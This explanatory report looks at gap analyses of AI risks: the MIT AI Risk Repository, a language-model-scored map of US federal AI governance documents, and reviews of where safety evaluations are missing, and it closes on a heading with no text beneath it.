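# Gaps in AI risk research: comparing catalogued risks with the work done on them

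## What a gap analysis of AI risks is and how one is made

A gap analysis of AI risks compares a list of the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm with the work that governments, researchers and companies do about those harms. The listed harms range from biased hiring software and voice-cloning fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own against human wishes. Academics, companies and government bodies have published dozens of these lists, nearly all of them after 2020. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) merged the lists they could find into a single database, which now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. No funder or regulator can attend to all of these at once, so a gap analysis is meant to show them which parts of the list get little attention.

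A *risk catalogue* is an organised list of the ways AI could cause harm, usually compiled from earlier lists. *Coverage* is the attention a risk gets in a specified set of documents, papers or tests. A *coverage gap* is a listed risk with little or no coverage in that set. *Neglect* means that a risk gets less work than it should. People often treat a coverage gap as neglect without noticing, and much of the argument about gap analyses concerns this inference.

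### The four steps

An analyst starts by choosing a risk catalogue. The choice limits what the analysis can find, because a harm that is not in the catalogue cannot show up as a gap. How finely the catalogue divides risks also matters. A broad heading such as "misuse" will nearly always have plenty of work under it, but if the catalogue lists fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation separately, one of them may have none.

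The analyst then picks material to represent the work being done on the risks, such as laws, research papers, tests of AI models, company safety policies or grants. Each type of material records one kind of activity. For example, an analysis of research papers would miss the work of a police unit that does a lot about voice-cloning fraud but never publishes a paper.

A person or a language model then classifies each document by noting which of the catalogued risks it mentions, and sometimes how thoroughly. From these notes one can calculate *breadth*, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and *depth*, the share of those documents that discuss it in substance. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a large project of this kind, in which CSET and MIT researchers set out to classify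 over 1,000 AI governance documents by risk and by several other features.

The last step is to compare the coverage with a *benchmark of need*, a measure of how much attention each risk deserves. Recorded harm and expert ratings are two possible benchmarks. An analyst who stops before this step has a list of coverage gaps but no grounds for calling any of them neglect.

The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which maintains the repository, keeps separate datasets that correspond to these steps: the catalogue itself, a map of governance documents, a tracker of reported incidents and a survey in which experts rate risks. On its *About Us* page, the group lists "where the gaps are" among the things that anyone trying to understand AI risk must keep track of. In its guidance on using the data, it asks users to distinguish reported incidents from predicted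 risks. This warning applies particularly to the fourth step, because a tracker of past harm doesn't cover harm that hasn't happened yet.

### An invented example

Suppose that a catalogue has three risks and that ten papers make up all the research on them. The figures below are made up.

| Risk | Papers that mention it | Papers that treat it in substance | Breadth | Depth | Incidents in the past year |
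|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | 8 | 6 | 80% | 75% | 20 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 60 |
| Price-fixing between AI agents | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% | 0 |

The mentions add up to 14 because a paper can mention more than one risk. Price-fixing between AI agents is the obvious coverage gap, since only one of the ten papers mentions it. Five papers mention voice-cloning fraud, which is reasonable coverage by number, but four of them mention it only in passing.

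The incident column is the benchmark of need. Of the eight papers that treat one of the risks in substance, six (75 per cent) are about hiring software, which accounts for 25 per cent of the incidents. Voice-cloning fraud accounts for 75 per cent of the incidents but has only one paper (12.5 per cent). By this standard, fraud is the risk that lacks research, while price-fixing looks, if anything, over-served, because it has one paper and no recorded incidents yet. If the benchmark were instead experts' ratings of how bad each harm could become, price-fixing might well be the largest gap, even though the ten papers would be the same.

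Even a poor match between papers and incidents would not show which risks are neglected. Banks may already have call-back checks that stop most voice fraud, so another paper would add little. Or most of the work on fraud may be in police reports, outside the ten papers. The six papers on hiring software, meanwhile, might repeat one another and give employers nothing they can use, leaving that risk neglected despite the coverage. An analyst can check a coverage gap by rereading the documents, but calling a risk neglected is a judgement about what ought to happen, and it needs evidence on how serious the risk is, who else works on it and what more work would achieve.

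Slattery and colleagues' own data show this problem. Of the risks in their database, 62 per cent arise after developers have released an AI system and only 13 per cent before. They write that the right split would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not collect. Yet in the same paper they suggest the low figure for pre-deployment risks caused by humans as an example of how the database can guide research priorities, although the count alone cannot justify those priorities.

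### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

The repository is the catalogue behind the governance map and the incident tracker, so choices made in building it carry over into those analyses.

Slattery and colleagues began with a systematic search of Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. They looked for records that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and follow-up work covered more than 17,000 records, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. Two team members screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each acceptance or rejection and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row.

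The team had picked four key papers in advance as a check, and the software had placed one of them several thousand records further down the ranking. They switched to a different ranking model, which placed that paper within the first two records. They then looked through the works cited in the documents they had accepted and the works that cited those documents, and asked the documents' authors and other experts what was missing.

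Their rules for inclusion favoured broad lists. A document had to propose its own classification of AI risks, and the risks had to apply across places and industries. The team excluded theses, book chapters, commentaries and documents in languages other than English. They also excluded work on a single category of risk, a rule they added after registering their plan for the review. Slattery and colleagues point out that a specialised list would be better for someone who wants the risks of AI in a particular field, such as medical diagnosis.

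Five team members then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and noting the page number. They kept each list as it was, so the same risk can appear many times. Unfair discrimination alone accounts for about 6 per cent of the entries classified in the domain taxonomy, or roughly ninety. The total of 1,725 is therefore a count of entries and a poor guide to how many distinct ways AI can go wrong.

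The growth of the database needs the same caution, because much of it reflects how finely a few recent authors divide their lists. The first version, in August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents. By that December, the database had over 1,000 entries from 56 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that a third version in April 2025 and a fourth in December 2025 each added nine documents, bringing the total to 74 documents and over 1,700 entries. The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, or some 67 each, compared with an average of 18 for the original 43.

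The team sorted the entries with a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing taxonomy that seemed close to what they needed, tried to classify a sample of risks with it, looked at what did not fit, changed the categories and tried again. They went through this process twice because some source documents classify risks by how they come about and others by the harm that results, and the team found no single scheme that could cover both.

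The *causal taxonomy* started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts dangerous AI by when it became dangerous and what made it so. The coders found "cause" too vague to apply consistently and replaced it. In the final version each risk gets a value on three points:

- entity: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about (38 and 42 per cent of entries)
- intent: whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal (35 per cent each)
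- timing: whether the risk arises before or after deployment (13 and 62 per cent)

The remaining entries fall under "other", usually because the source was unclear or because both values applied.

The *domain taxonomy* started from a 2022 list of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The entries that did not fit were mostly about failures and unsafe behaviour of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. A seventh domain and several new subdomains were added for them. The taxonomy now has 24 *risk subdomains*, the narrower categories that most gap analyses count. One of them, multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting with each other), was added after December 2024.

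| Domain | Subdomains | Documents that mention it | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 77% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | 26% |

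Coverage varies widely among subdomains. More documents mention AI system safety than any other domain, but two of its subdomains are the least covered of all. Multi-agent risks appear in 7 per cent of documents and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for unfair discrimination.

Coders put a risk that belonged in two subdomains, such as AI-generated disinformation, only in the one they thought most relevant, so the other looks emptier than it is. One person coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Of the 1,725 entries, 219 have no place in the domain taxonomy, and some critics argue that whole kinds of risk have no entry at all. The database also contains no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is, so users have to look elsewhere for a measure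 of how much research each risk needs.

### How much a single list covers

Slattery and colleagues also checked each source document against the finished taxonomy. The average document covers 67 per cent of the seven domains, but a document counts as covering a domain if it contains even one risk from it. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20.

The fullest document in the current repository, published in 2024 by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20 of 24 subdomains and so misses 17 per cent. It omits unequal performance across groups, the pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. An older figure, that even the fullest list misses about 30 per cent of the risks, still circulates. It comes from the 2024 version of the repository, which had 23 subdomains, of which the fullest document covered 16.

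Later accounts also changed the meaning of the older figure. In the paper it was a share of subdomains, but MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, announced it as a share of "the risks identified across all reviewed frameworks". The two quantities differ because a document can touch 70 per cent of the subdomains with a few dozen entries. FM magazine went further with the figure for the average document, 34 per cent of subdomains, and reported that companies were overlooking nearly two-thirds of them. The researchers had examined published classifications of risk, many of them academic preprints, not what companies do.

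Low coverage in a single document is also not always a fault. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues is among the lowest scorers, covering one of 24 subdomains, because its whole subject is multi-agent risk. But an analyst who used a typical published list as the catalogue would have no row for about two-thirds of the subdomains, and so could find no gaps there. This is a good reason to begin from a merged catalogue, though the figures don't measure how much work anyone does on the missing risks.

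### Where the method comes from

The idea of laying out a field as a grid and looking for empty cells is older than concern about AI. In international development and social policy, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) and the Campbell Collaboration, which commission and publish reviews of evidence, produce evidence gap maps. In a typical map, the rows are interventions, such as cash transfers or school meals, and the columns are outcomes, such as attendance or test scores. Each cell holds the studies of that intervention's effect on that outcome, and an empty cell means that there are none.

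Gap analyses of AI risks use the same grid as development maps, but their rows are harms, and their cells often hold documents that merely discuss a harm. Development maps include only studies or reviews of whether something worked. A full cell in a development map therefore means that evidence exists, but in an AI map it may mean only that many people have written about the subject.

Health researchers have gone further into the reasons for a gap. Robinson, in *A framework to identifying and characterise research gaps from systematic reviews*, observed that the methods for reviewing medical evidence were well defined but that there was no explicit process for identifying what the evidence lacked. Robinson's team at Johns Hopkins University had asked twelve centres in the United States and Canada that produce such reviews, and only four reported using an explicit framework for the purpose.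 The framework that the team published in 2011 has the reviewer describe each gap by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and setting, and then give the reason for it:

- there is too little information, or it is too imprecise
- the information is biased
- the results are inconsistent, or nobody can tell whether they are consistent
- the information is not of the right kind

In the invented example, voice-cloning fraud is a gap because there is too little research on it. If the one paper that studies it in substance came from a firm that sells fraud detection, bias would be a second reason. If there were three papers with conflicting results, the reason would be inconsistency. If all three had tested software in a laboratory when the question was how victims behave, they would be the wrong kind of evidence. Depending on the reason, the remedy may be more studies, independent studies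 or better-designed ones. A count of papers by risk can detect only a shortage of research, because biased, contradictory and irrelevant papers all add to the total.

The framework has had limited testing. In the pilot, different users described gaps at different levels of detail. Robinson, Akinyede and colleagues later evaluated a revised version in *Framework for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Review* and issued guidance on its use, but they left the study of its costs and benefits to future research.

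### Six views and three questions

People who work with these counts draw very different conclusions from them. Some hold that comparing laws and policies with a single shared catalogue shows which risks they barely cover. Others focus on testing and argue that nobody is really addressing a risk that has no test. Researchers who count what AI companies publish conclude that universities and governments must fill the gaps the companies leave. Some suspect that organisations leave out risks that are hard to measure or would cost them money. Sceptics answer that little work on a risk does not show that more is needed, since further effort might achieve nothing. Some critics doubt the catalogues themselves, which could be missing the risks that matter most.

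These views differ on three questions. The first is whether people can count coverage reliably, so that two people who read the same documents get the same answer. The second is what to compare coverage with, since the invented example gave opposite results when coverage was compared with incidents and with expert ratings. The third is whether gaps last or others fill them before an analysis is published.

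## The view that one shared catalogue shows where policy is thin

Reading one AI bill shows which risks it covers, but not whether other bills cover the rest. Few people could read every bill, and drafters use different terms for the same harm, such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "harmful bias". Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET argue that sorting every document by the same list of risks would get around these problems. In the resulting table, a risk that hardly any document covers has a nearly empty row, a gap that would be hard to notice by reading the documents one at a time.

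The MIT group intended this use from the beginning. When it released the repository in 2024, FM magazine quoted Neil Thompson, who heads the laboratory behind it, as saying that one aim of the wider effort was "to identify if there are gaps in our current approaches". In the same year, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, made a similar case about law. It argued that people were debating what new AI rules to write without a shared understanding of the existing ones, and that there was no accepted set of concepts for describing AI regulation and no systematic public collection of it.

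A shared list also lets people compare laws with other kinds of record. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) present a website in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* where a user picks a risk subdomain and sees its academic literature, reported incidents and governance documents side by side. They write that this reveals patterns that are "invisible when datasets are viewed in isolation", such as a risk that academics discuss at length but that has caused few recorded incidents. They caution that such comparisons are limited, because each incident goes under a single risk domain even if it belongs in several, and most of the governance documents are American. The website therefore leaves users to draw the connections themselves.

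The fullest published use of the method on laws is by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They describe their comparisons as "a diagnostic tool" for finding risks that warrant further investigation, and they write that low coverage does not necessarily mean a risk is poorly governed. CSET, which is also connected with the project, was less careful in its notice of the pilot, which said the work would help users see which risks governance strategies address and which they "neglect". The way the researchers collect and score the documents gives further reasons to avoid that word.

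### The AGORA archive

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains. It includes laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI. Human screeners decide what qualifies, using sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. They leave out a bill that mentions AI only in its opening "findings of Congress", but may include a law on self-driving cars that never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

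According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive is meant to hold every federal law and regulation on AI since 2020, enacted or proposed, and every enacted executive order. Staff add documents from US states and other countries as they come across them, so these are not a representative sample. When Arnold and colleagues described the archive in July 2024, it had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. By 23 March 2026, the date of the copy used for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current map, it had more than 1,000 documents, still mostly American.

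A "document" in this archive is often only part of a law. The defence authorisation act that Congress passes each year is long and mostly about other matters, with AI provisions scattered through it. Screeners enter each AI provision as a separate document, so one act can add many documents to the total. CSET counts 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from defence authorisation acts and concerned military or public safety uses of AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*.

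This way of counting gives defence a lot of weight. National security comes up in 415 (61 per cent) of the 684 documents that Hung and colleagues examined, and finance in 93 (14 per cent). A risk that worries the Pentagon, such as an enemy tampering with an AI system, will therefore tend to score well. The ranking of risks might look different if the screeners had entered each defence act as one document.

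### How a language model scores a document

The whole archive was too much for human readers. The MIT and CSET researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a task of this size, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model reads each document and gives it one of three scores on each of the 24 risk subdomains:

- *None*: the document does not mention the risk.
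- *Minimal*: there is a brief mention, of no more than a few sentences, without any specific measures against the risk.
- *Good*: the document explicitly describes measures against the risk, with clear procedures, and usually spends at least a paragraph on them.

For 684 documents, this comes to 16,416 scores. Minimal and good scores both count towards breadth, but only good ones count towards depth.

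The team started with a five-point scale. According to the podcast Learn By Doing With Steven, which summarized the April 2026 update from MIT and CSET, they switched to three points because the scores were more reliable, and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

Some documents still don't fit clearly on the three-point scale. A one-sentence ban on a dangerous use of AI is brief, which suggests minimal, but it is also a specific measure, which suggests good. Ten pages on job losses with no proposal for dealing with them are too long for minimal and too vague for good. The score then depends on whether the model gives more weight to length or to specificity. Hung and colleagues point out that depth measures how detailed a text is, not whether anyone could carry out its measures or whether they would help.

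Under another rule in the rubric, a document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. This matters most for the subdomain called *governance failure*, the risk that laws and oversight do not keep up with AI and so fail to control it. Nearly every document in an archive of AI governance describes some form of governance, so a careless reader could count almost all of them as covering this risk. A bill that sets up a council to oversee AI does not count unless it also describes how such a council might become ineffective, for example because it had no staff able to inspect an AI system.

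The model had trouble with this distinction. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* said that the model did not understand governance failure well enough to make that risk's high ranking reliable. The Initiative warns that, in the current results too, the model tends to find coverage where a text merely contains governance language. The figures for governance failure are therefore probably too high. Those for the least covered risks are less prone to this error, since the model is unlikely to mistake a text about committees and reporting duties for coverage of environmental harm.

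### What 684 federal documents cover

Hung and colleagues selected the 684 documents in AGORA that US federal authorities had proposed or issued and whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives the counts for the most and least covered risks and some in between.

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in depth | Depth |
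|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
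| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | n/a |

The 24 subdomains receive 2,628 mentions, or about four per document. Four subdomains account for 42 per cent of the mentions: system security (weaknesses that let attackers into an AI system), governance failure, robustness (whether AI works reliably) and competitive dynamics (a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems). The last four rows account for less than 2 per cent.

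Overall, only three in ten mentions come with detailed measures. The share doesn't reach 50 per cent in any subdomain, and it is below a third in 15 of the 23 that come up at all.

Exposure to toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm have only 38 mentions each. But 17 documents contain detailed measures on toxic content, which includes child sexual abuse material, and only two contain detailed measures on environmental harm, so legislators have far fewer texts to build on there. System security comes up in half of all documents, yet more than three-quarters of those contain no detailed measures on it.

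Competitive dynamics has the lowest depth of the widely covered risks, possibly because federal documents often cite foreign rivals as a reason to build AI faster. If the model counted some of these passages as mentions of a dangerous race, the figure of 251 documents would overstate how many treat the race as a risk.

The depth figures mean very little for risks with few mentions. The 11 per cent for multi-agent risks is one document out of nine, and a second would double it. Hung and colleagues mark the subdomains with 34 mentions or fewer for this reason. The figures for two of the better-covered risks also need checking, because the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons. If this is only a printing error, 160 documents mention fraud and 112 mention cyberattacks and weapons. If the model used the swapped definitions, the two counts should be reversed.

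Breadth is also low partly because many of the documents have no reason to discuss risks at all. One of the 684 is a section of a flood-monitoring law that creates a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions machine learning as a possible topic. Another provides AI training for federal purchasing staff. Neither has reason to discuss the centralisation of power, so comparing the risks with each other is more informative than asking why only 3 per cent of documents mention a particular risk.

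Hung and colleagues give every document the same weight, so the hydrology section counts as much as a major executive order. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids this problem by scoring only 21 prominent instruments, including the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's safety policy, against 29 kinds of risk. Every item in the sample matters, but the author picked them by hand, so the result depends on one person's idea of what is prominent.

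Not all 684 documents are in force. The set includes bills that Congress never passed, which is why Hung and colleagues say that they are mainly measuring "documentary attention". In the wider archive, 44 per cent of the legally binding kinds of document are in force, 43 per cent are defunct and 12 per cent are still proposals, according to the podcast's summary of the April update. A risk could therefore have respectable breadth in the table mainly because of bills that never became law.

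### Why some risks get so little

Hung and colleagues offer several explanations for the pattern. The thinly covered social and economic risks, such as inequality and the centralisation of power, concern who gains and who loses from AI. People disagree about these questions on principle, and so many parties are involved that even assessing the threat is hard. Multi-agent risks are new and highly technical. It is not yet clear what obligations an AI agent can take on, or who is accountable when several agents together cause a loss, so policymakers are unsure what to write.

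Hung and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers write more readily about a risk that fits an existing regulatory category. Privacy and computer security had agencies, statutes and specialists long before current AI systems, so drafters can adapt what is already there. They have nothing similar to adapt for the devaluation of human effort, meaning the loss of income and standing for people whose creative or skilled work AI can reproduce. More generally, Hung and colleagues observe that gaps tend to appear where harm is indirect or builds up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

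These explanations are plausible, but Hung and colleagues did not test them. Testing them would mean rating all 24 risks for how contested, diffuse or hard to monitor they are, without knowing the coverage figures, and then checking whether the ratings predict coverage. The explanations also fit the results less well than they first appear to, because governance failure and competitive dynamics are among the four most covered subdomains, yet belong to the same domain of the taxonomy as the thinly covered social and economic risks. Hung and colleagues set these two aside, arguing that they have more to do with the safety of AI systems. That is reasonable, but they made the exception after seeing the results.

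The MIT AI Risk Initiative has changed its interpretation of the pattern, although the ranking of the thinly covered risks barely changed between the two versions of its map. In the earlier version, it suggested that legislators were willing to put attention and resources into the safety of AI models rather than into "human centered risks", and oddly gave the welfare of AI systems as its example of such a risk. It has dropped that explanation and now says that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how directly it corresponds to established regulatory concepts. A low count could also reflect indifference, disagreement or lack of time, and the documents rarely explain why they omit a risk.

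Policy documents treat the well-covered risks in little depth, and there are two possible explanations. Drafters may keep a text short so that it stays useful as the technology changes. Or the text may be what Hung and colleagues call symbolic governance, which acknowledges a risk but contains nothing anyone could enforce. Their example is documents that tell an agency to draw up a roadmap for dealing with security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging it. Hung and colleagues add that readers cannot tell from length and detail alone which explanation applies.

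Their main reason for paying attention to thinly covered risks before they do much damage is that laws can take a long time to pass. Several of the laws in the set took over a year to get from proposal to enactment, and the slowest, the hydrology fellowship, took 664 days. If lawmakers wait until AI agents regularly cause losses by interacting with each other, rules may arrive well after the harm. The fellowship is a weak example, though, because its slow progress doesn't show how quickly Congress would act on something urgent.

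### The wider set of documents

The full archive of more than 1,000 documents gives nearly the same ranking. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists its least covered subdomains as AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. The federal set has the same bottom four in the same order, but inequality is fifth, with two fewer documents than environmental harm.

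The most covered risks differ a little more between the two sets. System security, governance failure and robustness lead in both, but privacy and transparency come next in the wider set, while competitive dynamics ranks fourth among federal documents. CSET reported that governance failure came first in the method's first run, a pilot on about 950 documents. System security overtook it after the team changed the scale and the instructions. The three least covered risks in the pilot were AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort, as they are now.

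The agreement between the two rankings is good evidence that the bottom of the ranking does not depend on the details of the scoring scale. It is much weaker evidence that lawmakers elsewhere overlook the same risks. The 684 federal documents come from the same archive and make up about two-thirds of the wider set, so the two rankings could hardly have been very different. The initiative warns users not to take the patterns as representative of AI governance worldwide. A separate count of European or Chinese documents would test whether lawmakers there overlook the same risks.

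The wider set of documents is also thin in a way that the 24 risks don't capture. According to the podcast's summary of the April update, most documents refer broadly to "AI systems" or "AI models", and few single out particular types, such as the most advanced models or those that anyone can download and modify. A document can therefore score well on a risk without including anything specific to the systems most likely to cause it.

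### The objection from general law

Critics can reply that many laws apply to AI without mentioning it, and that AGORA leaves them out by design. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, whether a manager or software rejects the applicant. Arnold and colleagues use this law to explain what the archive covers. It excludes the act itself but would include a federal regulation or guidance document that applies the act to racially discriminatory AI. The 87 documents on unfair discrimination in the federal set therefore do not include the most important law on the subject. Securities regulation and the common law of negligence are missing for the same reason.

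The objection also applies to some of the risks where policy looks thinnest. Antitrust law bears on power centralisation because it restricts monopolies in any industry. Pollution law bears on environmental harm because it applies to a power station whether or not it supplies a data centre. A legislator who thinks these laws are adequate has no reason to write a new one about AI, and the risk will then look like a gap in the map because existing law already addresses it.

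Arnold and colleagues accept that their archive is an incomplete guide to the law, but they defend leaving out general law on practical grounds. General law is "a potentially unbounded set", and lawyers can disagree about whether a particular statute applies to AI. An archive that tried to include all of it would have no clear limit, and a share of an uncertain total would mean little. They also note that the archive does include rules that adapt a general law to AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory tells users that analysis of the archive cannot replace a careful reading of the law for a particular place and sector.

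Hung and colleagues concede the same point but argue that the gaps still deserve attention. They give the example of finance and health care, which experts rate as highly vulnerable to AI risks but which get relatively little AI-specific coverage. Both sectors are heavily regulated, and existing rules may well handle much of the danger. But AI can also create problems those rules were not written for, such as decisions that nobody can explain or the manipulation of an algorithm. Where no general law fits, they add, a vague mention in an AI document may leave companies unsure what they have to do and free to pass responsibility to each other.

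This is a fair defence of the map as a list of places to look, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that the map shows where the law itself is thin. Existing law can also raise or lower a risk's coverage. Hung and colleagues say that a risk gets more attention when it fits an established regulatory category, but also that drafters may write less when existing rules already cover a use of AI. Privacy, with 184 documents, fits the first explanation. A risk with nine documents might fit the second, or there might be no law that covers it at all.

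The objection is strongest for discrimination, fraud and pollution, where courts and agencies have long experience with similar harms. It is much weaker for multi-agent risks, because negligence law is of limited use when nobody can tell which of several companies' agents caused the loss. It hardly applies to AI welfare, since no general statute was written with the interests of software in mind.

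To find out which gaps are real, someone would have to take each thinly covered risk and read the relevant law that AGORA excludes. For inequality and worse jobs, this would mean reading employment and social security law to see what protection workers have when an employer automates half of their job and cuts the pay for the rest. The search would also have to cover state and local law, which the federal study leaves out, and private standards. Hung and colleagues recommend this kind of research but did not attempt it.

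## The view that a risk without a test is not being addressed

A law can require a company to stop its AI system from giving dangerous advice, but someone still has to find out whether the system gives it. Some researchers therefore look for risks that no safety test covers, rather than risks that no law covers. They argue that a developer cannot show a risk is under control without a valid way to measure it. Without a test, the developer doesn't know how serious the problem is, whether a fix has worked, or whether the next model is worse.

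Two reviews from Google DeepMind are the main source of this position. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, called the absence of evaluations for a risk "a clear signal" that nobody can yet evaluate that risk in generative AI. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, concluded more cautiously that developers often either do not assess such harms or do not report what they find. The possibility of unreported tests weakens the argument, because a review cannot count them.

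### The three evaluation gaps

Weidinger and colleagues gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. An evaluation could be a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers, or a method such as an experiment with users or *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. They included an evaluation only if someone had applied it to a generative AI system and published the results.

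Rauh and colleagues repeated the exercise with a systematic search. They went through academic databases and the major models' technical documents, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They collected more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023.

Both teams sorted the evaluations by type of harm, using six broad areas that run from offensive content to damage to the economy and the environment. They also sorted them by *modality* (whether the output is text, image, audio or video) and by how much of the context around the model the evaluation considers, which they divided into three layers. For misinformation, a researcher at the capability layer tests how often a model gets facts wrong. At the human interaction layer, the researcher studies whether users believe the errors, which may depend on whether the product labels its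 output as AI-generated. At the systemic layer, the researcher studies effects on society, such as whether people lose trust in the news.

The two reviews found the same three gaps:

- *Modality gap*: few evaluations deal with anything except text.
- *Risk gap*: several kinds of harm have few evaluations or none.
- *Context gap*: most evaluations examine the model alone and ignore its users and its effects on society.

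The clearest gap was in evaluations of modalities other than text. In the 2023 review, 75 per cent of evaluations targeted text. Both reviews found only four evaluations for audio and none for video, although systems could already generate convincing speech and music. Researchers knew, for example, that speech recognition works worse for some dialects, but Rauh and colleagues found no tool for checking whether AI-generated speech has the same problem.

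The risk gap also affects harms that look well covered. The 2023 review included 83 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, and the 2024 review included 95. But 21 of the 95 measured bias by checking whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women, and six of those measured nothing else. Tests for bias by age, religion, disability or social class were much rarer.

Both reviews list harms to human autonomy, such as emotional manipulation, and socioeconomic and environmental harms among the three areas least covered by tests. They differ on the third, which is leaks of private or hazardous information in the 2023 review and malicious use in the 2024 one. Their cut-off dates were only about two months apart, so the wider search is a more likely explanation for the difference than a burst of new tests. The ranking of these areas is therefore less reliable than the finding that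 some areas have few tests.

Rauh and colleagues attribute the context gap partly to convenience. Developers tend to publish evaluations when they announce a model, and these evaluations mostly measure what the model can do. Outside researchers can query a commercial model through its public interface but often cannot inspect its training data or filters. AI engineers are also most familiar with automated tests.

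### Tests that exist but that developers rarely use

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Only nine dated from 2020 or earlier, while 59 came out in 2024, so by then the field was not short of tests overall. But 113 were only in English, and very few contained messages like those real users send. Researchers wrote many of the prompts themselves or had a language model generate them. A growing number of datasets contain *jailbreaks*, elaborate prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These may resemble what a skilled attacker would type, but they reveal little about the danger to a vulnerable person who asks for help without bad intent.

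Röttger and colleagues then checked which datasets developers used for the 29 model releases behind the top 50 places on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported no safety results in the release documents for 13 of these, including GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time. Across the 29 releases, developers used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once.

Some of the 144 datasets came out too late for these models, so the low number looks a little worse than it is. However, 85 of them were available by the end of 2023, and the five that developers used most dated from 2020 and 2022. Of the 16 releases that reported safety results, 11 relied at least partly on private test data. A count of public tests can therefore overstate what developers measure, because they ignore most of those tests, and understate it, because they also use private ones.

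The published comparisons also depend a lot on which tests the researchers select. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues) compared three leading safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) with AIR 2024, a taxonomy of risks that appear in eight government documents and 16 company policies. The taxonomy has 314 specific risks in 45 mid-level categories. SALAD-Bench covered 32 of the 45 categories, HEx-PHI 23 and HarmBench 12. Twenty-one of the categories appeared in at most one benchmark, and none of the three benchmarks covered automated decisions in areas such as lending and housing, or discrimination against legally protected groups.

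The gap on discrimination is surprising, since Röttger and colleagues list 33 datasets on social bias, one of which tests for biased decisions. The gap was in the three benchmarks, not in the available tests as a whole. Zeng and colleagues chose benchmarks built similarly to their own, which they based on all 314 risks and present in the same paper. They acknowledge leaving out many other safety benchmarks.

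### Sorting exam questions by the EU's list of risks

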